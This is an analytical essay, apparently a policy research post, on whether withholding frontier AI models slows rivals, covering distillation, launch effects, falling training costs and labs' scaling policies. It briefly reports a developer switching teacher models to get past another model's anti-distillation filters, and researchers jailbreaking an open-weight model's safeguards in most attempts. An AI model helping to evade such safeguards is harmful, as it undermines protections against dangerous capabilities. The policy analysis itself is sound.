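The filters also don't explain why K3 improved on earlier open models. It got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot may have trained it on security tasks, or its better programming and planning may have carried over to hacking. Anthropic reports that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities even when the collected answers contain little about the subject, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. That would explain K3's improvement, but it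 weakens the argument that filters explain its low score. Together, the two effects could explain almost any result, depending on how large each is assumed to be.

Results on other skills could help distinguish between these explanations. If filters are responsible, K3 should also be unusually weak in the areas of biology that Anthropic blocks, but do well on long, unfiltered programming tasks that are as hard as building exploits. If K3 also does poorly on those programming tasks, it more likely struggles with long tasks in general.

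Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers a partial comparison. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill hacking skills from Fable before it released GLM-5.3 in August. Fable's filters thwarted the attempt, so Z.ai's staff turned to the leading model of another American company, whose safeguards they judged weaker. They used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers. GLM-5.3 was strong at building exploits, while K3 had built no full exploit a month earlier.

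This is some evidence that a developer can use a teacher model to improve one dangerous skill, and that one company's filters achieve little when a rival's model is an adequate substitute. It doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 needed a teacher. Z.ai had written its own security exercises from public records of software flaws. Because such exercises have checkable answers, the company could also have used them for reinforcement learning on GLM's own attempts. Z.ai cared enough about hacking to create the exercises, and that priority alone might explain much of the difference between GLM-5.3 and K3.

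### The late arrival of GLM-5.5

The evidence on K3 and GLM-5.3 concerns companies that could still access American models somehow. A follower losing some of that access would help show how much it matters. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be such a case. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the model was late, partly because American developers had strengthened their safeguards against distillation.

The timing is plausible. Anthropic says it improved its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5 in June, and with Fable 5.1 it made the model's hidden reasoning harder to extract. Z.ai was collecting hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June. If Z.ai had planned its next model around a steady supply of it, it would have had to distill a different model, pay people to write examples or rely more on its own models.

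However, the explanation came from an anonymous source, and its reliability depends heavily on who that was. An employee of Z.ai could know the real cause but might prefer to blame American restrictions for an internal problem. An American official would have a reason to say the safeguards were working. An outsider might be repeating what others in the industry assumed.

GLM-5.5's size may also have contributed to its delay. A larger model takes more computing to train, and its developer has to divide the work among more chips, any of which can fail. It also generates its attempts more slowly during reinforcement learning. A company that moves to a much larger model could easily miss its planned date even if its supply of training data were intact. Reuters' source called the safeguards only part of the reason, and without knowing how large a part, the delay can't be used to estimate how much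 distillation had helped.

Earlier American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips may also have contributed to the delay. On 16 November the US government said it would tighten them further. The new restriction came too late to have caused a delay already under way, but it will make future delays harder to interpret, because Chinese developers will face tighter limits on computing and on distillation at the same time.

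Even a delay caused entirely by the safeguards would be an imperfect measure of the lasting value of access. A team that suddenly loses its teacher model has to rebuild part of its training process, so its next model may be delayed more than later ones, and the delay would then overstate that value. The delay could also understate it, because Z.ai still has the answers it collected earlier and older models that learned from them. A company that had never had a teacher model might be much further behind.

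The report about GLM-5.5 is thinly sourced, but it deserves more weight than such a report normally would because this is the only one of these cases in which someone connects reduced access with a delayed release. It supports the view that distillation was saving Z.ai some time, but it cannot show whether that was two weeks or several months.

### Main reason or one factor among several

People who agree that distillation happened disagree about how much it mattered. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none estimated how much distillation contributed.

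Other American statements are more moderate. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Kratsios, in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. An article in Just Security argues only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The public evidence clearly supports the Just Security claim. It supports Anthropic's claim less well, and it does not establish that distillation was the main reason for China's progress.

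After the dispute over K3, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation altogether in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and to Chinese models that it considers world-leading. The short interval is a fair objection to the claim that a Chinese model copied the newest American one, but Chinese developers could still have used earlier models, and learning quickly from released models would itself tend to shorten the interval.

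The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Reuters reported that in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others also defended the technique in an open letter that month, urging policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unauthorised data collection. How common or legitimate distillation is does not affect how much time it saves. If American developers also learn from Chinese open-weight models, distillation speeds up both sides and affects the gap between them less than it affects either side's progress.

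Lambert's view is closest to that of the two people who spoke to Reuters, but more detailed. He accepts that a follower without its own training process for a skill can improve enormously by distilling from the leader in that skill. He also thinks Chinese developers use hosted models as a substitute for computing they cannot buy. But he expects distillation to matter less as followers approach the frontier and do more reinforcement learning. He is not a neutral judge, because he favours the release of open models and has built some himself, partly with data from other models. But he has first-hand experience, and his account explains how a company like Moonshot could collect a great deal from Claude and still have done most of the difficult work itself.

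The two descriptions given to Reuters may be compatible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from eight months to four, and that without distillation it would have fallen only to six. Distillation would then account for half of the narrowing. An official could reasonably call it the main reason if no other single cause contributed as much, and an engineer could reasonably call it one factor among several. The real disagreement is about how far the gap would have narrowed without distillation.

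A Chinese developer could estimate how much time distillation saves by training the same base model with and without answers from American models, then working out how long its own methods would take to close the gap. Anthropic's distillation experiments measure how much a model improves with a teacher, but they cannot show how soon Alibaba or Moonshot would have reached the same level without one.

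## What a launch reveals and sets off without copying

A developer that never trains on a rival's outputs can still learn from the rival's launch. It learns that a capability is possible and often gets a rough idea of how the rival achieved it. If the product sells, the developer also learns that people will pay for the capability.

### How proof helps a follower

Suppose a research project would cost $30 million and be worth $100 million if it succeeded. A company that puts the chance of success at 20% expects to get back $20 million, so it turns the project down. After a rival demonstrates the capability, the company might raise its estimate to 80% and expect to get back $80 million. It would then have a reason to fund the project, even though it had learned nothing about the method.

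Hints about the method shorten the work. If ten approaches look equally promising and a team tests one a month, it will find the right one after 5.5 months on average. If an announcement narrows the list to two, the average falls to 1.5 months. A team with enough chips to test all ten at once would save computing power instead of time.

Outsiders learned different things at different stages from GPT-3, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

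| Model | What the announcement revealed | What the developer's paper revealed | What only hands-on use revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Nothing beyond the paper | Size, design, training data and test scores, but not the training software | Striking practical skills, such as writing working code |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Its accuracy and a few broad features of its design | The full design and training method, about seven months later | Nothing at first, because outsiders could not run it |
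| o1 (2024) | Its scores, and that reinforcement learning on long reasoning had produced them | No paper explained the method | Its answers to new questions, summaries of its reasoning, and the length of the hidden part |

### GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how models like GPT-3 spread. DeepMind caught up first. It finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Companies in South Korea, Israel and China announced models of similar scale during 2021. Cottier estimates that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM.

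Most of these developers wanted to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it to another language. Cottier counted Meta's OPT-175B as the first successful deliberate copy. It came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. He later added that OPT-175B was very likely much less capable overall than GPT-3, so a faithful copy may have taken longer.

Computing power was the main obstacle for most followers, and engineering skill came second. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. Meta paid about $1.7 million two years later, largely because chips had improved. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to reproduce the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with donated computing but only reached 20 billion parameters. Its members already believed that a larger model would work, so further proof would not have helped them.

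DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier concludes that they lacked the insight that scaling up language models would bring such large and predictable benefits. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google could have built such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure that it would have been a priority. A demonstration can greatly speed up a company in this position.

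Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up followers, ahead of donated computing and free training software. Much of that publicity came from hosted access. OpenAI deliberately made the paper dull and published it without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API posted examples of the model writing software. DeepMind's researchers would have noticed the paper without social media, so the examples probably mattered more to executives and funders.

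Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. To get there, he first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people in the field would have expected:

- The average trend in training compute implied 25 months.
- Language models often used about ten times as much compute as their trend predicted, and allowing for that implied two months.
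- One researcher's opinion implied about 12 months.

He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives an average of 11 months. He then lowered the figure to six, partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. The result is an informed guess, since the inputs were as far apart as two and 25 months.

In the best direct testimony, Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This makes some acceleration likely, though access may not have caused it. Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from the effects of the later publicity and of what DeepMind's staff had heard privately before either. If OpenAI had published the paper but never opened the API, followers might have lost most of the six months or very little of it.

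A leading developer that withholds its own model can't stop other companies from publishing components that help others build one. OpenAI did not release its training software, but the chip maker Nvidia released a package called Megatron-LM, which Meta and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs both used. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, datasets and smaller models spread first and make the large model easier to build.

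### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner example, because followers had proof that it worked but no access to it. DeepMind showed its results at a protein-prediction competition in late 2020 and published the full method on 15 July 2021. A group of academics published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, the same day.

According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from sets of related sequences. They also knew that it used attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to one another, and a component that treats a rotated protein as the same protein. They did not know the detailed architecture, the quantity that training minimised or DeepMind's other training innovations.

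On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% for the accuracy of the overall shape, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. A short description was therefore enough for a strong team to come close. The ten-point gap may reflect details that only the paper disclosed, but a difference in computing could also explain part of it. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, RoseTTAFold used about half as much (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹).

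The team was unusually well placed because it came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for decades. It would have kept improving its methods even if DeepMind had said nothing. The team took seven months after seeing the demonstration, and no comparable group worked without it.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that the results improved with more training and more time to reason. It hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the method.

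On 22 January 2025, about four months after the announcement, Moonshot's researchers published their method in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same week. The announcement had given both companies a direction, but they still had to work out much of the method. DeepSeek reported that rewarding correct final answers worked better than rewarding individual steps of reasoning or searching through branching solutions, both of which it had tried without much success.

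The fast response to o1 is weaker evidence than RoseTTAFold for the effect of merely proving that something can be done, because rivals could also use o1. They could see its answers and a summary of its reasoning, and because OpenAI charged users for the hidden tokens, they could measure the length of its reasoning on each problem. Some followers also trained on its answers, as the team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did in November 2024. However, DeepSeek's experiment with an older Qwen model does show that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without o1's outputs.

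Later followers had much more to work with. DeepSeek published its method and R1's weights, and as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepSeek's r1*, users could read R1's chain of thought, whereas OpenAI had hidden its own model's.

R1 also seems to have needed far less compute than o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The tenfold difference mainly suggests that DeepSeek's base model took less compute to train, which was not a result of o1's announcement. The o1 estimate is based on the assumption that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. R1's total is also mostly pretraining. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, R1's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens account for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

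Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within two weeks of the announcement. Even if true, this could support either side, because Anthropic may have needed only OpenAI's hint or may already have been close to the same result. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so outsiders saw a lag of five months.

Epoch AI doubts that reproducing others' innovations can make up for having a tenth of the computing power. A follower that understood a new method on the first day would still have to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to find out what works despite other companies' demonstrations. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their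 models.

### ChatGPT and the discovery of demand

Rival researchers learned little technically from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had built it on a model that finished training early that year, and Google had published a paper on its own large language model, PaLM, in April. The surprise was how many people wanted to use ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

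Competitors reacted quickly to ChatGPT. In December the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Google had already shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, so Bard's arrival is good evidence that ChatGPT hastened a release, but not that it hastened Google's research.

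The effect on research probably came later, through funding. Revenue and investment pay for the chips that train the next models, and a popular product helps rivals raise money too. It is hard to say how much investment would have come anyway. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

Anthropic could have launched first. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

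An October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this decision as a costly signal, which it defines as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. The report argues that by waiting, Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Helen Toner, one of the report's writers, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in praising its competitor.

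Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is better evidence of its intentions than of what waiting achieved. Waiting could delay the rush only until another company launched a similar product, which OpenAI did within about eight months. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public might have discovered chatbots a few months earlier. Or Claude might have attracted little notice, since Anthropic was a small company and even OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular.

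Restraint may have become harder since then. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, and links the change to competition between developers.

A new model can quickly take revenue from existing ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the typical frontier model had lost half its share of revenue. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The decline was a little faster in programming and did not occur in translation.

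A developer that sells mainly to programmers therefore has a strong reason to respond to a rival's launch. But strong new models arrive almost continuously, so withholding one would reduce the pressure to respond only slightly. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than large companies with long contracts. And because the market was growing, a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as before, even though its market share was much smaller.

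### A closer race

A launch can narrow the gap between competitors as well as speed them up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers the narrower gap the more important effect. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

He worries that a leader in a close race cannot pause without losing its lead. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and needs six months to make an advanced system safe. It can do the work and still be two months ahead. If its launches have helped the follower cut the gap to four months, the same work leaves it two months behind. If safety measures made the leader's system slower or less capable, a rival without them could also overtake it. When many competitors are near the front, at least one may well skip the safety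 work.

Bostrom's main argument is mainly about publishing source code and scientific ideas, which hosted access does not involve. He treats openness about capabilities separately and finds that it could intensify the race but also lets governments and the public see what is coming and prepare. A public launch mostly reveals capabilities, so his main argument applies to it only as far as rivals can work out the method from the product.

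He also thinks timing matters. Information that a developer releases long before the critical stage might have spread by then anyway, in which case early openness has little effect on how close the final race is. Openness could even reduce the pressure if competitors trusted that they would share the benefits whoever won. An ordinary commercial launch gives them little reason to believe that.

### Whether rivals already race as hard as they can

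Some people who used to worry about announcements now think announcements make little difference. On this view, the serious developers are already convinced that advanced AI is worth enormous sums, buy all the chips they can, and hear about each other's progress through staff, investors or spies. Proponents compare this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from most of the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If they are right, secrecy about AI would keep the public uninformed without slowing competitors much.

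This is more plausible now than in 2020, when Google had the means to build a model like GPT-3 and did not make it a priority. But a company working at full capacity can still change what it works on. After o1, a developer could move chips from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning without increasing its total spending. A launch could then bring one capability forward and delay others, even if the company's overall effort stayed the same.

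Several observations would help to decide between the two views:

| Observation | If launches add a lot | If rivals already race flat out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and staff inside rival companies | Move towards the new capability within weeks | Follow the existing plan |
| Start dates of similar projects | Cluster after surprising launches | Have no relation to launches |
| Testing time before rivals' releases | Gets shorter after a launch | Stays about the same |
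| Investment in other developers | Rises above its earlier trend | Continues on its earlier trend |

Release dates alone cannot settle the question, because a company may release a finished model sooner without having built it any faster, as with Bard. Project start dates are more useful. A launch did not cause a project that began before it, though it may still have brought that project more money and people, as Irving's account of Gopher suggests. Surprising launches are also a better test than expected ones, since a rival that expected the result may have adjusted its plans months earlier.

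Outsiders rarely see these internal records, but even the date a project began can be informative. Z.ai, for example, wrote its own security exercises before it released GLM-5.3. If it began them soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 without opening it to the public, the announcement alone may have redirected Z.ai's work. If it began them the previous winter, Z.ai was already moving in that direction before the announcement.

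## The argument that capabilities arrive regardless

If rivals already work as fast as they can, a developer that withholds a model may delay the capability very little. People who hold this view rely on three premises:

- Several developers have similar chips, data and staff, so when one of them reaches a capability, others are close behind.
- The cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so more developers can afford it each year.
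- Knowledge leaks through papers, staff who change jobs, theft and open-weight models, so no developer keeps a method to itself for long.

People who make this argument conclude that the capability would arrive at almost the same time even if one developer withheld it. In the notation used earlier, W (a follower's wait if the leader withholds its model) is barely longer than R (the wait if the leader releases it). The premises are good reasons to think that most capabilities arrive eventually. They give weaker support for "almost the same time", because the timing depends on how rich the rivals are and how much they have already learned from the leader.

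### Rivals with similar means

The best evidence for this argument comes from companies with resources similar to the leader's. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, Logan Graham, who heads its team for testing dangerous abilities, predicted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would release similarly capable models in six to 18 months. The same article cites a source who said OpenAI was already finishing one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and it scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests.

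GPT-5.5 is a good example of a capability arriving independently. OpenAI is very unlikely to have learned it from Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had never opened that model to the public and a few weeks is far too short to build a frontier model in response to an announcement.

It is less clear that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. When Epoch AI compared the two models in June, it found that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models. On newer, harder tests of turning a known flaw into a working attack, the partners' version was clearly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated that the partners' version was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13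 months), and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (90% interval: one to five months).

If a model is seven months ahead of the trend in April, ordinary progress would have produced it around November. November falls within Graham's range, so GPT-5.5 beat his forecast on the easier tests but probably not on building exploits.

Outsiders may not have had to wait at all for AI that can find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than searching a whole program for it. But the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly run several other AI tools on their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and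 raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview may therefore have been far ahead of the alternatives at exploiting flaws but only slightly ahead at finding them.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models, so neither could have trained on the other's. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so anyone with a capable enough model might find them. The companies pointed out that this is not limited to American laboratories. They also endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

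The two companies are withholding their methods and exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness or how far apart the discoveries were. Even if they worked separately, one of them could have had a hint. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The paper showed its readers that a language model could do original work in cryptography. OpenAI might well have tested its models on such problems anyway, but the paper was available evidence that the effort would be worthwhile.

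A more basic limit of these cases is that the second company also held back in both. Axios' source expected OpenAI to give its new model only to a small set of companies, OpenAI reserved a less restricted GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, and neither company has published its cryptographic findings. The cases are good evidence that a rival with similar resources can soon produce a capability even if the first company withholds it, but the public still cannot use that capability until one of the companies that has it lets them.

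### Falling costs

Pilz and colleagues give examples of training costs falling quickly. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost to train two years earlier.

The efficiency gains that let a small developer train last year's best model also let a large one train something better, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. As a result, the developers that spend the most on computing usually reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread. If a skill appears suddenly once models pass a certain size, the biggest spenders may be the only ones to have it for a while. Falling training costs therefore support the claim that capabilities spread, but they also imply a period when very few developers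 have them.

Pilz and colleagues do not estimate the length of that period, but the rates they cite allow a rough calculation. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 24 months, and the amount of computing needed to train an image classifier halved every nine. Together, these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, and the leader's budget only just covers the new capability, the follower can afford it after

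log₂(10) / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 22 months.

This fits Mosaic's claim of a tenfold saving in two years. At that rate, a follower with half the leader's budget would need only six or seven months to match the leader's model.

The calculation assumes that the follower's budget stays the same and that the follower gets every efficiency gain as soon as the leader does. A follower will reach the same capability sooner if it raises its spending, and later if it has to rediscover the leader's secret improvements, which Pilz and colleagues list among the main limitations of their model. The argument from falling costs therefore depends partly on how much of the leader's knowledge leaks to followers.

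### Leaks

Capabilities clearly spread through publication, as when DeepSeek released R1's method and weights. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021.

Developers also take the theft of weights seriously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of the most dangerous models be able to withstand even well-resourced thieves. The policy's change log shows that Anthropic was far from this in May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its most capable models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company reasoned, perhaps sensibly, that the misuse it feared was more likely to come through a universal jailbreak than through stolen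 weights.

Other leaks depend on someone having released a model. If Z.ai trains an open-weight model partly on Claude's answers, other developers can learn from that model without using Claude. Counting the open-weight model as evidence that Claude's release made no difference would be circular, because the knowledge leaked through hosted access to Claude.

### Followers with a tenth of the computing power

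OpenAI's success is little evidence of what a much poorer company could do without access to the leader's models. By the calculation above, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait 22 months. Yet CAISI put the overall lag of two leading Chinese models at only six to eight months. For such a company to catch up in seven months through falling costs alone, costs would need to fall about fiftyfold a year, rather than 3.6-fold.

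Something else must be closing the gap, and distillation is an obvious candidate. If distillation made a follower's computing four times as effective, the calculated wait would fall from 22 months to about nine. On this reading, the capability would still arrive without distillation, but more than a year later.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the tenfold difference is in total spending on computing, and that Chinese developers may put a larger share of theirs into training. Algorithms for language models may also improve faster than those for classifying images. If the real gap in training compute is only twofold, falling costs alone would let Chinese developers match a model six or seven months after its release. The measured lags are consistent with either a large compute gap and a lot of help from distillation, or a small gap and hardly any help.

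They can also reply that poorly funded followers do not matter much as long as rich ones release their models. If Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI releases an equally capable one two months later, Z.ai can learn from OpenAI's instead, much as it switched teacher models when Fable's filters got in its way. This is a good reply, but it makes the whole argument depend on what the few richest developers choose to do.

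### What rivals owe to earlier releases

Even the richest developers have built their models while rivals' models were publicly available. OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code until Anthropic cut them off in August 2025, and years of public launches had shown every developer which products sell. So GPT-5.5 reached its level without Mythos Preview but with some help from Anthropic's earlier models. How much that help mattered is unknown, though OpenAI also had its own coding models.

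The usual answer is that a developer cannot undo past releases, so it has to decide what to do with its next model given what its rivals have already learned. This reasoning holds for a single decision, but less well for a policy of releasing or withholding every model. Suppose a follower trails by six months when it can learn from each new model, and each consecutive model withheld adds two months. Withholding one model would extend the lag to eight months, and withholding four would extend it to 14. With these invented numbers, a developer could correctly conclude that one release makes little difference and still be wrong about the combined effect of its releases.

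GLM-5.3 is a harder case for the argument than GPT-5.5. If it equals Mythos Preview at building exploits, an open-weight model reached that level less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, sooner than the low end of Graham's forecast. But Z.ai trained it with the help of American models. Its speed is evidence that withholding one model did not stop the skill from spreading, but much weaker evidence that the skill would have spread as quickly if every leading developer had withheld its models.

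### What a few months are worth

A short delay can be valuable if defenders need time to finish protecting their systems. In the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to cryptography without the newly found weaknesses, with critical systems finishing earlier. On that schedule, they will be done by July 2027, but some systems may still be exposed if an adversary finds the weaknesses in March.

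The two companies act as though such months matter. They wrote that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, yet they restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping with new attacks. These positions are consistent, because a company can believe that others will eventually find a weakness and still want to delay that discovery.

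Other companies have described a similar deadline for ordinary hacking. In August more than 100 of them, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, signed an open letter with OpenAI and Anthropic warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. They wrote of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). All of these companies sell computing, software or AI services that defenders might buy, so they had a commercial reason to sound urgent. But if they are roughly right, a three-month delay could be a large part of the time available.

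The reply is that a delay helps only if people can use the extra time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders might use their better models to defend against attackers with weaker ones, for instance by detecting intrusions automatically. They also warn that some skills favour the attacker. Even a very good model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model. In such a case, an extra three months would delay the danger but do little to reduce it, unless governments used the time for something else, such as controlling access to laboratory materials.

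The leader's advantage can also disappear. Once models classify handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, a better model is hardly more useful, and everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If an attack needs only a certain level of skill, a follower that reaches that level is as dangerous as the leader, however much better the leader's model has become.

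### When every developer expects the others to release

The prediction that others will release anyway can help make itself true. Suppose four developers reach a dangerous capability in January, March, June and October, and a fifth, which releases everything it makes, reaches it the following March. The first developer expects the second to release, so it decides that holding back would delay public access by only two months and releases its model. The others, seeing that the capability is already public, release theirs too.

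If all four developers had held back, the public would have waited 14 months. Each developer correctly believed that holding back alone would have caused no more than two months of that delay.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The old version committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that he and his colleagues did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic gave up commitments that included a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. But other companies see Anthropic as one of the competitors blazing ahead, and they can now justify their own decisions in the same way.

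Anthropic argues that a developer cannot fix this by stopping alone. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is strong if the others would carry on. But it also serves Anthropic's financial interest in continuing, and nobody can test it unless a developer stops.

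Events in 2026 suggest that developers sometimes copy each other's restraint. OpenAI reportedly planned a limited release for its competitor to Mythos Preview, and the two companies agreed to keep their cryptographic methods secret. These may have been easy cases, because both companies were working closely with the US government on the cryptography and an attack on the internet's foundations would have harmed them too.

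GLM-5.3 shows how such restraint can end. Z.ai published its weights, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Like the fifth developer in the example, Z.ai had no part in any understanding between the American companies. Those companies' restraint could delay public access only until an outside developer caught up, so it matters a great deal whether that developer needs their models to catch up.

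### The argument in companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have written versions of the argument into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and stricter safeguards for those with "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of threat. If a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. Critics objected to this provision when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported.

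Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay the development and release of a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable only if it can replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

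| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the change | A competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms it | Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| What changes | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability | The promise to delay lapses |
| What limits the change | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor | The company must explain its reasoning in a published report if it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |

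If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this gives Anthropic a way to signal that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high, even if it goes ahead. Anthropic also promised that if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it does.

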